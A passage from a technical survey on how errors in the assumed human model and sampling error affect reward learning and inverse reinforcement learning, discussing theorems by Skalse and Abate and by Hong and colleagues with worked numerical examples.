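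In a synthetic test with up to 50,000 comparisons, the error fell as labels accumulated and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, as the theorem predicts. But with the most accurate beliefs in that test, the last two terms of the full bound add up to about 8, while any two rewards the method allows are at most about 4.4 apart on the same scale. The bound is therefore useful for predicting how the errors change, but too loose to show how large they are in practice or which is larger.

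It also leaves out the error that worries Christiano, because the mismatch is in the learner's model of the world and the person's answers are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### When model error overtakes sampling error

The ticked-box example is simple enough to calculate the sizes directly. Let $b$ be the pull that the learner ignores and $q$ the probability that the person chooses A. With $n$ choices, the average squared error of the estimated value difference is approximately

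$$b^2 + \frac{1}{n\,q(1-q)}.$$

The $b^2$ comes from the false human model and the rest from sampling. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{1}{q(1-q)\,b^2},$$

and beyond that number of choices the human model is the larger source of error. For a true difference of 1 and a pull against A, the formula gives the following.

| Pull | Probability of choosing A | Choices at which the errors are equal |
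|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 490 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 51,000 |

The formula is rough for very small samples. With two choices and a pull of 1.5, the person picks the same option both times in slightly more than half of cases, and maximum likelihood then gives an infinite estimate. But a pull this strong clearly outweighs chance almost from the start, whereas a pull of 0.1 takes hundreds of choices to matter as much as chance. At 490 choices, the errors from this weaker pull and from chance are both only 0.1 on a true difference of 1, so neither is likely to change which option the learner prefers.

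The same rule explains a result in Zolnouri and Cayci's paper. They find that the statistical term falls to the scale of the other terms after on the order of $1/\varepsilon_b$ comparisons. Those other terms are proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}$, so the number of labels again varies inversely with the square of the remaining error.

When data are scarce, even a correct human model can make the estimate worse. Suppose B is ticked in half of the person's choices, and nothing pulls on the other half. A learner that allows for an unknown pull has to estimate the value difference from the choices without a tick. A learner that ignores the pull uses all the choices, which roughly halves the variance of its estimate but adds some bias. If the pull is 0.1, ignoring it gives the more accurate estimate until the learner has about 2,000 choices. If the pull is 1.5, the correct model is more accurate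 after about 11 choices. An engineer with a few hundred labels may therefore have good reason to keep a human model known to be slightly wrong.

So the main problem can differ between a robot that learns from ten demonstrations and a reward model that developers fit to a million comparisons. If each demonstration is as informative as one choice and the pull is 0.1, the robot's sampling error is about 0.7, so a perfect human model would reduce its total error by only about 1%. With a million choices between the same two options, the sampling error is 0.002, and the error from the pull is 45 times as large.

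A million comparisons can still be too few if the reward has many unknowns. At 490 choices per pair, they cover only about 2,000 unrelated pairs. With more pairs, each gets fewer choices on average, and sampling error becomes the larger problem again.

The balance changes again if a machine adds up many learned rewards, as in planning over many steps. Sampling errors in different pairs partly cancel, but errors from a pull that is always in the same direction add up. With 100 pairs, 100 choices per pair and a pull of 0.1 against the option the machine is evaluating, the sampling error in each pair is 0.22, about twice the error from the pull. In the total over all 100 pairs, the sampling error is 2.2 and the error from the pull is 10.

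## How much error in the human model the standard assumptions tolerate

In the ticked-box example, the error in the learned reward is proportional to the error in the human model. A learner that ignores a pull of 0.1 gets the value difference wrong by 0.1. If this held in general, engineers could improve their human models step by step and accept the small errors that remained. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate asked whether it does, and they extended the analysis in later papers. For each standard human model, they work out how a person can depart from it before a learner with unlimited data reaches wrong conclusions.

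How much error the standard assumptions tolerate depends heavily on the kind of error. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about the noise parameter $\beta$ by a factor of 1,000 and still rank every policy correctly, but an error of one part in a thousand in the person's discount factor removes any useful guarantee. Both results follow from facts about reward ambiguity.

### A definition of robustness

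The person acts according to $g$, but the learner assumes $f$, so it learns a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Whether $R_H$ is good enough depends on the task. Any reward with the same best policies as $R^*$ is enough for a machine that only has to find those policies, but a machine that also has to rank worse policies needs a reward that puts policies in the same order as $R^*$ does. Let $R_1 \equiv R_2$ mean that two rewards are interchangeable for the task. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold.

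| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$ | Whatever the true reward is, the learner infers one that serves the task equally well |
| No impossible behaviour | For every $R$ there is an $R'$ with $f(R') = g(R)$ | Some reward explains anything the person might do |
| Tolerable ambiguity | If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$ | The learner would also succeed if its model were true |
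| Actual error | $f \neq g$ | The model really is wrong |

A second version of the definition takes the size of the error into account by replacing $R_1 \equiv R_2$ with the requirement that the STARC distance between the two rewards is at most $\varepsilon$.

The theory bans impossible behaviour because it makes no assumption about what a learner does when no reward fits. This leaves out the common case where the learner picks the closest fit. For example, when the default operated only between A and B, no scores for the three options reproduced the person's choices, and maximum likelihood produced a compromise. Under the definition, every such mismatch is a failure, however good the compromise is.

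The tolerable ambiguity condition applies to the learner's model $f$, even though the data come from $g$. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) justifies it with an example of four rewards. Rewards 1 and 2 are close together, as are 3 and 4, but the two pairs are far apart. Under $f$, rewards 2 and 3 produce the same behaviour, so the learner can't distinguish them, but the real person never behaves that way. With reward 1 or 2, they act as $f$ predicts for reward 1, and with reward 3 or 4, they act as it predicts for reward 4. The learner therefore always infers a reward close to the true one, but only because the person happens to avoid the ambiguous behaviour, and the condition rules out cases that depend on this kind of luck.

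Because of this condition, a proof that a human model is "not robust" may be evidence about misspecification, ambiguity or both. A model can fail the definition because a false assumption misleads the learner, or because the model would be too ambiguous even if it were true.

### Why a wrong model can't make up for ambiguity

If the person's real way of acting leaves the reward too ambiguous for the task, no wrong model is robust to it. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ lead the person to behave identically but are not interchangeable. The learner therefore infers the same reward, $R_3$, in both cases. $R_3$ can't be interchangeable with both $R_1$ and $R_2$, so the learner fails for at least one.

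The same argument gives a numerical bound if we measure the distance between rewards. If the learned reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, then $R_3$ is within $\varepsilon$ of both $R_1$ and $R_2$, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If they are at the maximum distance of 1, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

The factor of two allows a case that Skalse and Abate call somewhat pathological, in which a learner with a wrong model has a smaller worst-case error than one with the correct model. Suppose the observed behaviour is consistent with two rewards that are $2\varepsilon$ apart. A learner with the correct model would pick one of them and could be off by $2\varepsilon$. A learner with a wrong model might always infer a reward halfway between them and never be off by more than $\varepsilon$.

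### Which mistakes are harmless

The most useful result in the theory describes exactly which mistakes a model tolerates. If $f$ has tolerable ambiguity, it is robust to a different model $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for some change of reward } t \text{ with } t(R) \equiv R \text{ for every } R.$$

In other words, the person must act exactly as someone who fits the model would act with a different but interchangeable reward. The learner then infers that other reward, which works equally well for the task. Skalse and Abate gave an early version of this result in 2023.

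Suppose the person has $\beta = 0.5$ and the learner assumes $\beta = 1$. The person then behaves exactly like someone with $\beta = 1$ who values everything half as much. This mistake is harmless because halving a reward preserves its ranking of all policies. But a pull of 1.5 towards B has the same effect as raising B's value by 1.5, which can reverse the ranking.

Even a pull of 0.01 fails the definition, because the condition has to hold for every reward. Someone who prefers A by 0.005 would appear to prefer B. The learner with a pull of 0.5 in the earlier example ranked A and B correctly only because the true difference was 1.

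A similar result holds when error is measured as a distance between rewards. If a model determines the policy order, as Boltzmann rationality does, the inferred reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for some reward at most $\varepsilon$ from the true one. A slightly wrong model is therefore safe if its errors are equivalent to a slight change in the ranking of policies. But small errors in the predicted behaviour or in the model's parameters can be equivalent to a large change in that ranking.

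To tolerate any misspecification, a model must also distinguish between some rewards that are interchangeable for the task. Suppose instead that two rewards produce the same behaviour under $f$ exactly when they are interchangeable. Swapping one for the other then never changes the behaviour, so it cannot produce a wrong model. This $f$ tolerates no misspecification because it already has all the ambiguity that the task allows.

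Under Boltzmann rationality, a person's choice frequencies reveal how much better one option is than another. Choosing between A and B requires knowing only which is better, so mistakes that distort only the size of the difference do no harm. Less ambiguous models should therefore tend to tolerate more mistakes. Skalse and Abate's theorem and the explanation that follows it support this reading, although one sentence in their paper states the opposite.

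### What the three standard models tolerate

Only potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number preserve the whole policy order. Of these, only multiplication changes Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing $\beta$. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model and its weight $\alpha$.

| Assumed model | The learner gets the best policies right if | The learner gets the whole policy order right if |
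|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person's likeliest actions in each state are exactly the best ones | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | The person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same best policies | Only $\alpha$ is wrong |
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |

The last entry has one trivial exception, an environment with a single state and two actions. For Boltzmann rationality, the theorem also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally. Skalse and Abate expect that many reasonable algorithms could work without this condition, because they would treat an action that never appears in the data as merely rare.

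A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still get the best policies right if the person doesn't follow the exponential formula and often makes mistakes, as long as no mistake is as likely as the best action. Random slips usually satisfy this condition, but a strong bias doesn't, because it makes a mistake the person's usual choice. For instance, Steinhardt and Evans's procrastinator Alice was more likely to wait than to work on each of the first eight days, although working was best. The theorem therefore supports part of Christiano's argument. Learners can cope with many kinds of noise without modelling them correctly, but not with systematic errors.

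Ranking all the policies correctly is much harder. The noise parameter may depend on the reward, so a person may be more careful when more is at stake overall, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose the commuter is sleepier at home, with $\beta = 0.5$ there and $\beta = 1$ at the office. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ everywhere still finds the best policy, which is to go to the office and stay.

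The inferred reward misranks the alternatives to the best policy. For a commuter who starts at home, never leaving the house and travelling back and forth at every step are both worth 9 less than the best policy under the true reward. Under the inferred reward, travelling back and forth is still worth 9 less, but never leaving is worth only 4.5 less. This error matters only if the machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose between these two.

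Reward learning that assumes one standard human model doesn't reliably tolerate behaviour that follows another, either. In the example of the traveller choosing between trains, without discounting, the direct journey is worth 2. The journey with changes is worth 2.3 if the traveller makes the connection and $-3$ if not, so someone who never errs chooses it.

A traveller who fits the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha = 1$ also values the freedom to act at random. If reading and sleeping are equally good on the direct train, the freedom to do either adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and raises the soft value to 2.69. On the other train, acting at random risks a missed connection, and the soft value is $\ln(e^{2.3} + e^{-3}) = 2.30$. The traveller therefore takes the direct train about 60% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the direct journey is better, so a machine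 acting for the traveller would take the slower direct train even if it never misses a connection.

The optimality model tolerates no error because optimal behaviour contains exactly the information needed to find the best policies and no more, so any deviation changes the conclusion. If the commuter stays at home 29% of the time, a learner that assumes optimal behaviour must conclude that staying and leaving are equally good. This is a strong reason to prefer a noisy model, even when nobody knows how much noise to assume.

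Skalse and Abate argue that tolerance for the wrong noise level is probably not peculiar to these formulas. Suppose that behaviour changes continuously with the reward, but never changes when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant. We could then shrink any reward towards zero without changing what the person does, so every reward would produce the behaviour of someone who wants nothing. A continuous model in which behaviour depends on what people want must therefore respond to the size of the reward somewhere. Behaviour would then carry information about size that the learner doesn't need, so some mistakes about size would be harmless.

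### When similar behaviour hides opposite rewards

A human model might be called slightly wrong if, whatever the person's reward, the policy it predicts is within a small distance $\delta$ of the real one. Skalse and Abate prove that the error in the inferred reward stays below $\varepsilon$ for all such mistakes exactly when the model always predicts policies more than $\delta$ apart for rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

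A small error in the human model can mislead the learner when the model predicts nearly the same behaviour for two very different rewards. A person with either reward could act as the model predicts for the other. This behaviour would depart only slightly from the model, but the learner would always mistake each reward for the other.

No continuous human model passes the test for any $\delta$ above zero and any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The proof uses rewards close to zero. Someone who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model is enough to swap their inferred preferences, even though the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. Weaker preferences bring the two percentages closer together, so any error, however small, can reverse some preference.

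Skalse and Abate concede that the example isn't worrying on its own, since few people are so close to indifferent. But they show that setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the numbers larger without giving the person more to gain or lose. For example, the commuter's office could have a potential of 10, with each step spent staying there worth an extra 0.01 under one reward function and an extra $-0.01$ under another. Both reward functions then contain numbers as large as 9 and $-10$. They rank all policies in opposite orders, yet the commuter's choice probabilities differ by less than one percentage point in each state.

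A minimum on the stakes would help. If a person's values for A and B always differ by at least 0.5, the person picks the better option at least 62% of the time, and a mistake of less than 12 percentage points can't reverse the ranking. With three or more options, the stakes need a maximum as well. Someone who likes tea vastly more than anything else almost never picks coffee or water, so a tiny mistake about how often they do can reverse the ranking of those two. With both limits, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy can make the error in the reward arbitrarily small if the model's predictions are accurate enough. The theorem therefore depends on people whose stakes are extremely low or extremely high.

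When people have low stakes, a wrong choice loses them almost nothing. STARC distance doesn't show this, because it compares each loss with the full range of what policies can achieve. But we can't ignore everyone who chooses nearly at random, because their stakes may not be low. Someone with $\beta = 0.01$ who values A at 1 more than B also picks A 50.25% of the time, and loses 1 in value whenever they pick B. A learner that doesn't know the noise level can't distinguish a person who hardly cares from one who cares but chooses carelessly.

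The theorem applies to limited data too, because a policy estimated from samples also differs slightly from the real one. After 40,000 choices, the standard error on a probability near one half is 0.25 percentage points. If the true probability of choosing the better option is 50.25%, the majority of the sampled choices will still favor the wrong option about 16% of the time. No fixed number of choices is enough for every possible reward, and neither is any fixed accuracy of the human model. Unlike error in the human model, though, sampling error can be reduced by collecting more choices.

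### Mistakes about the discount factor or the dynamics

The human models also include a discount factor and transition dynamics, because the value of an action depends on both. Neither is easy to get exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and engineers often have to estimate the dynamics from data.

If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the learner provably can't guarantee an error below 0.5, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. The same is true if the dynamics differ, even for a single action in a single state. Both theorems cover all three standard models.

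Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, which is a slight overstatement. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart. But a learner that ignored the person completely and reported that they want nothing would also be off by exactly 0.5 for anyone who wants something. In the worst case, then, a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor does no better than one that ignores the person.

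Both proofs rely on the ambiguity results for new environments. The proof for the discount factor involves the person's value, the learner's and the one the machine will use when it acts on the reward. Since the person's differs from the learner's, at least one of those two differs from the machine's.

If the learner's model uses a different discount factor from the machine's, potential shaping gives a reward $R^\dagger$ for which the model predicts the same behaviour as for $-R^\dagger$, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders at the machine's discount factor. The model then fails the condition of tolerable ambiguity, and the error can reach 1. If the person's discount factor differs from the machine's, two opposite rewards make the person behave identically. The learner can't be close to both rewards, which gives the bound of 0.5.

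It follows that a better human model would help only if the machine uses the person's own discount factor. In that case, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy can remove the error by correcting its discount factor. The underlying problem is then the wrong human model, although it does harm by introducing ambiguity. If the machine uses any other discount factor, correcting the learner's model does not solve the problem, because the person's behaviour fits opposite rewards even under the true model. Ambiguity is then the limiting problem, and the theorem restates the difficulty of using a reward in a new environment.

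The commuter example shows how much the worst case can differ from an ordinary one. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.9, while the learner and the machine both use 0.91. If the commuter has the office reward, the learner infers a reward only about 0.0025 away from it in STARC distance, and the mistake does almost no harm.

Another commuter gets a reward of 180 for travelling to the office, $-19$ for each step spent staying there and $-200$ for travelling home. This commuter behaves in exactly the same way, so the learner infers the same reward, which is 0.83 away from this commuter's true reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee because the learner can't exclude commuters like this one. It doesn't show that a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor usually makes large errors.

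Mistakes about the dynamics can combine all three sources of error. An engineer who estimates how often buses come early from 1,000 arrivals will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. When the learner uses this estimate, the shortage of data becomes a false assumption in its human model. As before, the harm depends on which rewards remain possible. This error changes the average value of a ride by at most 0.16 if every ride is worth between 0 and 10, but by more than 30 for the passenger with the extreme values of 1,000 and $-990$.

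A more realistic model of human psychology would not necessarily remove this weakness. Skalse and Abate show that the weakness affects every human model that depends on the reward only through the optimal action values $Q^*$, because redistribution leaves those values unchanged. If a designer added habits, defaults and lapses of attention to such a model, a learner using it would still have no guarantee when the dynamics are wrong.

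The proof for the discount factor applies to any model in which potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect this to be true of models in which people discount exponentially, by a fixed factor per step. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters such as Alice.

### What the worst case leaves open

All these guarantees must hold for every reward under consideration, so a single bad pair of rewards breaks them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and they define robustness relative to a set of possible rewards so that others can study narrower sets. The positive results for Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy hold for any such set, as long as the harmless changes of reward stay inside it, but the theorems about the discount factor and the dynamics assume that every reward function is possible.

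A narrower set of rewards can also support a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to a set of simple rewards, the learner picks a reward from that set whenever one fits, and the human model is robust within it. The error is then at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 95%. But the designer can't confirm from the person's behaviour that the chosen set is right.

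Skalse and Abate conclude that their results are a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's preferences. They recommend that engineers examine learned rewards carefully, combine behavioural data with other sources, and design algorithms that are more robust to wrong assumptions. They also suggest that a less demanding measure than STARC distance might allow weaker guarantees.

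The challenge is serious for anyone who needs a guarantee without assumptions about the reward. The theorems show that assumptions sufficient for a guarantee have to rule out pairs of very different rewards that produce the same or nearly the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume there are no such pairs, and prove that the error in the reward can then stay in proportion to the error in the human model.

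## When a better human model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues prove that even a small difference between a person and the assumed human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that the error in the model limits the error in the inferred reward if behaviour responds sharply enough to the reward.

### How the theorems measure error

A list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights a driver puts on speed and safety, describes the reward. The learner uses maximum likelihood to compute an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the true weights $\theta^*$. The reward error is the squared distance between the two, $\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. If the true weights are 2 and 1 and the learner infers 2.3 and 0.6, the error is $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$.

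The model error is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts given the person's true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets. This differs from the model's fit to the data. The learner that ignores the ticked box fits the person's choices perfectly, but its model error is 0.27.

Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the correct human model would recover the true weights. This assumption excludes ambiguity and sampling error.

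### A person built to mislead the learner

The paper's negative result, Theorem 2, starts from a finite set of demonstrations and constructs a person for whom those demonstrations are the most likely. This person's behaviour can be as close to the assumed model as we like, yet the reward inferred from the demonstrations can be arbitrarily far from the true reward.

For example, suppose a driver tries to stop at a target. The model predicts that the stopping points follow a bell curve around the target with a standard deviation of 1. The real driver's target is at 0, and the driver behaves as the model predicts in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000, but in the other attempt stops within an interval 0.0002 wide around the point 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.005 because this happens so rarely. But the interval is so narrow that the probability density there is higher than at 0. The most likely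 stopping point is therefore 10, and a learner that sees only stops at 10 will put the target there.

Hong and colleagues point out that the most likely data set need not be typical. In this example, the driver's odd habit produces no stop near 10 in 99% of data sets with 100 attempts. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every person and every data set, but it gives little reason to expect such errors in practice.

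### The positive theorem

Theorem 3 limits the expected reward error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\overline{D}_{KL}.$$

Here $\overline{D}_{KL}$ is the average model error. The number $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, as a function of the reward weights, must curve downwards by at least $c$ everywhere and in every direction. Both the person's actual policy and the assumed model must meet this condition.

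With unlimited data, curvature limits how far a given model error can move the learned weights from the true weights $\theta^*$. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the person's actions. The learner picks the $\theta$ with the lowest $L$. Because the curvature of $L$ is at least $c$, $L$ is at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ higher at a distance $d$ from that minimum. At $\theta^*$, $L$ is exactly $\overline{D}_{KL}$ higher than it would be for a perfect prediction, one that matches the person's true action probabilities, and no $\theta$ can do better than that. So if $\theta^*$ is a distance $d$ from the minimum, $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2 \le \overline{D}_{KL}$, which rearranges to the bound.

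In the ticked-box example, the curvature is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of choosing A, the same quantity that measured how much information each choice carries. If the value difference must lie between −1 and 1, the model's curvature is at least 0.197. The person's curvature is lowest at a difference of −1, where the pull of 1.5 reduces the probability of choosing A to 7.6%, so $c = 0.076 \times 0.924 = 0.070$. The bound is $(2/0.070) \times 0.273 = 7.8$, while the actual squared error is $1.5^2 = 2.25$.

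This bound is useless, because two numbers between −1 and 1 can't have a squared difference above 4. The short argument above needs only the model's curvature, which gives a tighter bound of 2.8. The theorem becomes informative when the pull is weaker.

| Pull against A | Model error | Bound on squared reward error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.273 | 7.8 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
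| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

With a pull of 0.5, the bound keeps the inferred difference within 0.61 of the true difference of 1, so the learner is guaranteed to rank A above B.

By the theorem, a better model lowers the upper bound on the reward error, but the error itself can still rise. Suppose a person values A and B equally and makes the same number of choices between them on each of two web pages. A default adds 1 to the log-odds of A on the first page and subtracts 1 on the second. A learner that ignores both defaults correctly infers a difference of zero between A and B, because the two mistakes cancel. If the designer corrects the model for the first page only, the model error halves from 0.11 to 0.055, but the inferred difference moves to −0.5. The guarantee holds as the model error approaches zero, but not for each improvement along the way.

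### When the condition fails

Strong log-concavity usually requires a limit on how large the rewards can be. Someone who strongly prefers A already chooses it almost every time, so an even stronger preference would hardly change their behaviour. In the ticked-box example, the multiplier $2/c$, calculated from the model's curvature alone, is about 10 if the value difference can be anywhere between −1 and 1, about 300 for a range of −5 to 5, and about 44,000 for −10 to 10. With no limit, $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

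Limited rewards aren't always enough. Hong and colleagues give a navigation task as a counterexample. Navigation can break the condition when people take the same road for opposite reasons. For example, a walker at a junction might choose between a road home, which is worth 0, and a road to a square with a busy café and a quiet park. If $\theta$ is how much the walker likes crowds, the café is worth $\theta$ and the park $-\theta$, so the road to the square is worth whichever is larger. A Boltzmann-rational walker takes it 88% of the time if $\theta$ is either 2 or −2, but only half the time if it is 0. The probability therefore dips in the middle instead of bending downwards. We can't tell whether the walker loves or avoids crowds from their turns at the junction, but we could by watching what they do in the square.

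Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it holds in typical cases. The objection is fair, because an engineer has to check for each task that the condition holds with a reasonably large $c$ before using the theorem to conclude that a better model will help.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

The theorem's corollaries cover people with false beliefs about the transition dynamics and myopic people, who discount the future more than the learner assumes. These corollaries bound the reward error in terms of the false belief or the discount factor, which are easier to interpret than a KL divergence.

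The link runs through the values of actions. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the learner assumes a discount factor of $\gamma'$ and the person's is $\gamma$, no action's value changes by more than

$$\Delta = \frac{|\gamma - \gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

For a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$, this produces a KL divergence of at most $\Delta^2/2$, so the inferred weights are within $\Delta/\sqrt{c}$ of the true ones. If the person's discount factor is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.51, $\Delta$ is 0.04. If the values are 0.9 and 0.91, $\Delta$ is 1.1, which may be too large for a useful guarantee. The same error of 0.01 matters more for people who look further ahead, because it affects more future steps.

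False beliefs about the dynamics have much the same effect. A person who slightly misjudges where an action leads also slightly misjudges its value, and the error in value grows with the number of future steps that depend on the action's outcome.

### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and human data

Hong and colleagues tested these ideas in gridworlds with discrete states and actions, where an agent moves between the squares of a small board, and in Lunar Lander, a continuous-control game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. In both, they simulated people with a known reward who acted under biases such as myopia or false beliefs about the dynamics. They varied the strength of each bias to change the model error, then compared that error with the error in the inferred reward. They also derived a natural bias from real human demonstrations and repeated the comparison.

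Small model errors did not lead to large reward errors in either the simulated or the human-data tests. The paper plots its results as curves, so they are better evidence for the general trend than for any particular rate. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar reason to work on human models. In that paper, assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the type of bias did when the learner knew the bias.

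These experiments are good evidence that people with ordinary biases don't resemble the driver with the strange habit. They are weaker evidence about $c$ outside games, because researchers can only measure reward error in tasks where they already know the goal, and such tasks tend to have simple rewards that behaviour reveals fairly well.

### Why the pessimistic theorems can also be true

Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong discount factor removes any useful guarantee, but Hong and colleagues give a guarantee for the same kind of mistake. Both can be right because they measure reward error differently and allow different sets of rewards.

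STARC distance and squared distance differ most for people who are nearly indifferent between options, on whom the perturbation theorems rely. If the learner reverses such a person's preference of 0.01, the STARC distance is 1 but the squared distance is only $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. If the true difference is 1 and the learner infers 100, the squared distance is 9,801, but the ranking is correct and the STARC distance is zero.

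In either case, squared distance can limit regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward, but it doesn't measure it. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most $e$ at every step, optimising it loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in total, as long as the machine uses the same discount factor and dynamics in both calculations. Zolnouri and Cayci also show how to convert errors in reward weights into errors in value. But this loss is absolute, whereas STARC distance is relative to what the person had at stake.

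The difference in allowed rewards matters more for the theorems about discounting and dynamics. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. If the only unknown is the value of each step spent staying at the office, the learner infers about 0.99 instead of 1. But if the learner can freely choose the rewards for all four actions, potential shaping leaves the likelihood flat in some directions, so $c$ is zero and Theorem 3 gives no guarantee. The pessimistic proofs use these reward changes, which the optimistic theorem excludes by assumption.

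The formula suggests that $c$ measures how strongly the data identify the reward. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, no positive $c$ exists along the line between them. If they predict nearly the same behaviour, $c$ is small, so the factor $2/c$ that multiplies the human model's error is large. Identifiability therefore seems relevant to Hong and colleagues' question, although they describe it as orthogonal. This is an inference from their theorem, not a claim they make.

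Suppose two people both value A at 0.3 more than B, and each person's log-odds of choosing A are 0.05 lower than the learner's model predicts. One is careful ($\beta = 1$), the other is careless ($\beta = 0.1$), and the learner knows both values. Its predictions are wrong by about 1.2 percentage points for each person. It infers a difference of 0.25 for the careful person, which has the right sign, but −0.2 for the careless person, so it concludes that they prefer B. The squared error is 100 times as large for the careless person, although the model error is almost the same, because their behaviour reveals so little about the reward.

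The same pattern appears when people judge an AI system without seeing everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) represents the evaluator's beliefs as an operator that maps the value of each possible course of events to the value the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. If different values always lead to different evaluations, a small error in the learner's model of those beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The size of the error in the inferred values depends on the operator's inverse.

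For example, suppose a system does a job well or badly and the evaluator sees only a clean or a messy log. If the evaluator thinks a clean log means a 60% chance of good work and a messy one 40%, the evaluations of the two logs differ by only 0.2 times the true difference in value between good and bad work. A learner that assumes 55% and 45% will infer a difference twice as large as the real one. If the evaluator instead believes 95% and 5% and the learner assumes 90% and 10%, the learner overestimates the difference by only 12.5%. Each assumed probability is off by 5 percentage points in both cases, but the error has less effect in the second because the logs are much more informative.

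Sampling error has a similar multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies ratings of whole episodes on a scale and derives a bound that divides the sampling error by the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some combination of features hardly varies in the data. Weakly identified rewards therefore need more data and are more vulnerable to a wrong human model.

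This penalty doesn't apply to predicting behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the error in predicted behaviour into a sampling term that shrinks as $1/n$ and a term for the wrong model. If the model never assigns too low a probability to the person's actual behaviour, the second term is at most about twice a KL divergence, with no division by $c$. The penalty arises only when inferring the reward from behaviour, as Christiano's distinction between predicting people and understanding their goals would suggest.

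Randomness in behaviour helps with that step. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes people who always take the best action, because randomness makes the reward identifiable in its setting. It allows for people whose behaviour matches what its model predicts for a slightly different reward. The learned reward carries over to new environments as well as the person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual sampling error.

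Engineers can therefore reduce the harm from a wrong human model without correcting it, by collecting choices that respond more strongly to the reward. Suppose the person in the ticked-box example chooses between three As and three Bs, and each extra item is worth as much as the first. The true difference is now 3, but the default still lowers the log-odds of choosing the As by 1.5, so the person chooses them 82% of the time. A learner that still ignores the default infers a difference of 1.5 for three items, or 0.5 for each, and correctly ranks A above B. Making the difference much larger would eventually stop helping, because the person would choose the As almost every time and the learner would need far more data to tell how much better they are.

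## What experiments show about the size of each error

Theorems give upper bounds on each error, but the bounds are usually too loose to show which error is largest in a particular task. To find out, researchers need tasks where they know the true reward and can vary the human model and the amount of data separately. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan came close to this setup in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with known biases.

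### Simulating biased people

A rational person in these simulations plans with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can come next:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

The simulation starts with rough guesses for the values, puts them into the right-hand side of the equation to get better ones, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues simulate a biased person by altering one part of the equation.

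Softening the maximum produces a Boltzmann-rational person. Changing the probabilities produces optimists, pessimists and people who misjudge how much control they have. To model misjudged control, the simulation raises each probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results. An outcome with a 90% chance then seems 99% likely with $n = 2$ and 55% likely with $n = 0.1$. Changing the rewards produces people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Replacing the sum of present and future reward with a maximum produces people who care mostly about the best moment of an experience. Changing the discounting produces hyperbolic discounters like Alice, and myopic people, who either discount heavily or plan only a few steps ahead.

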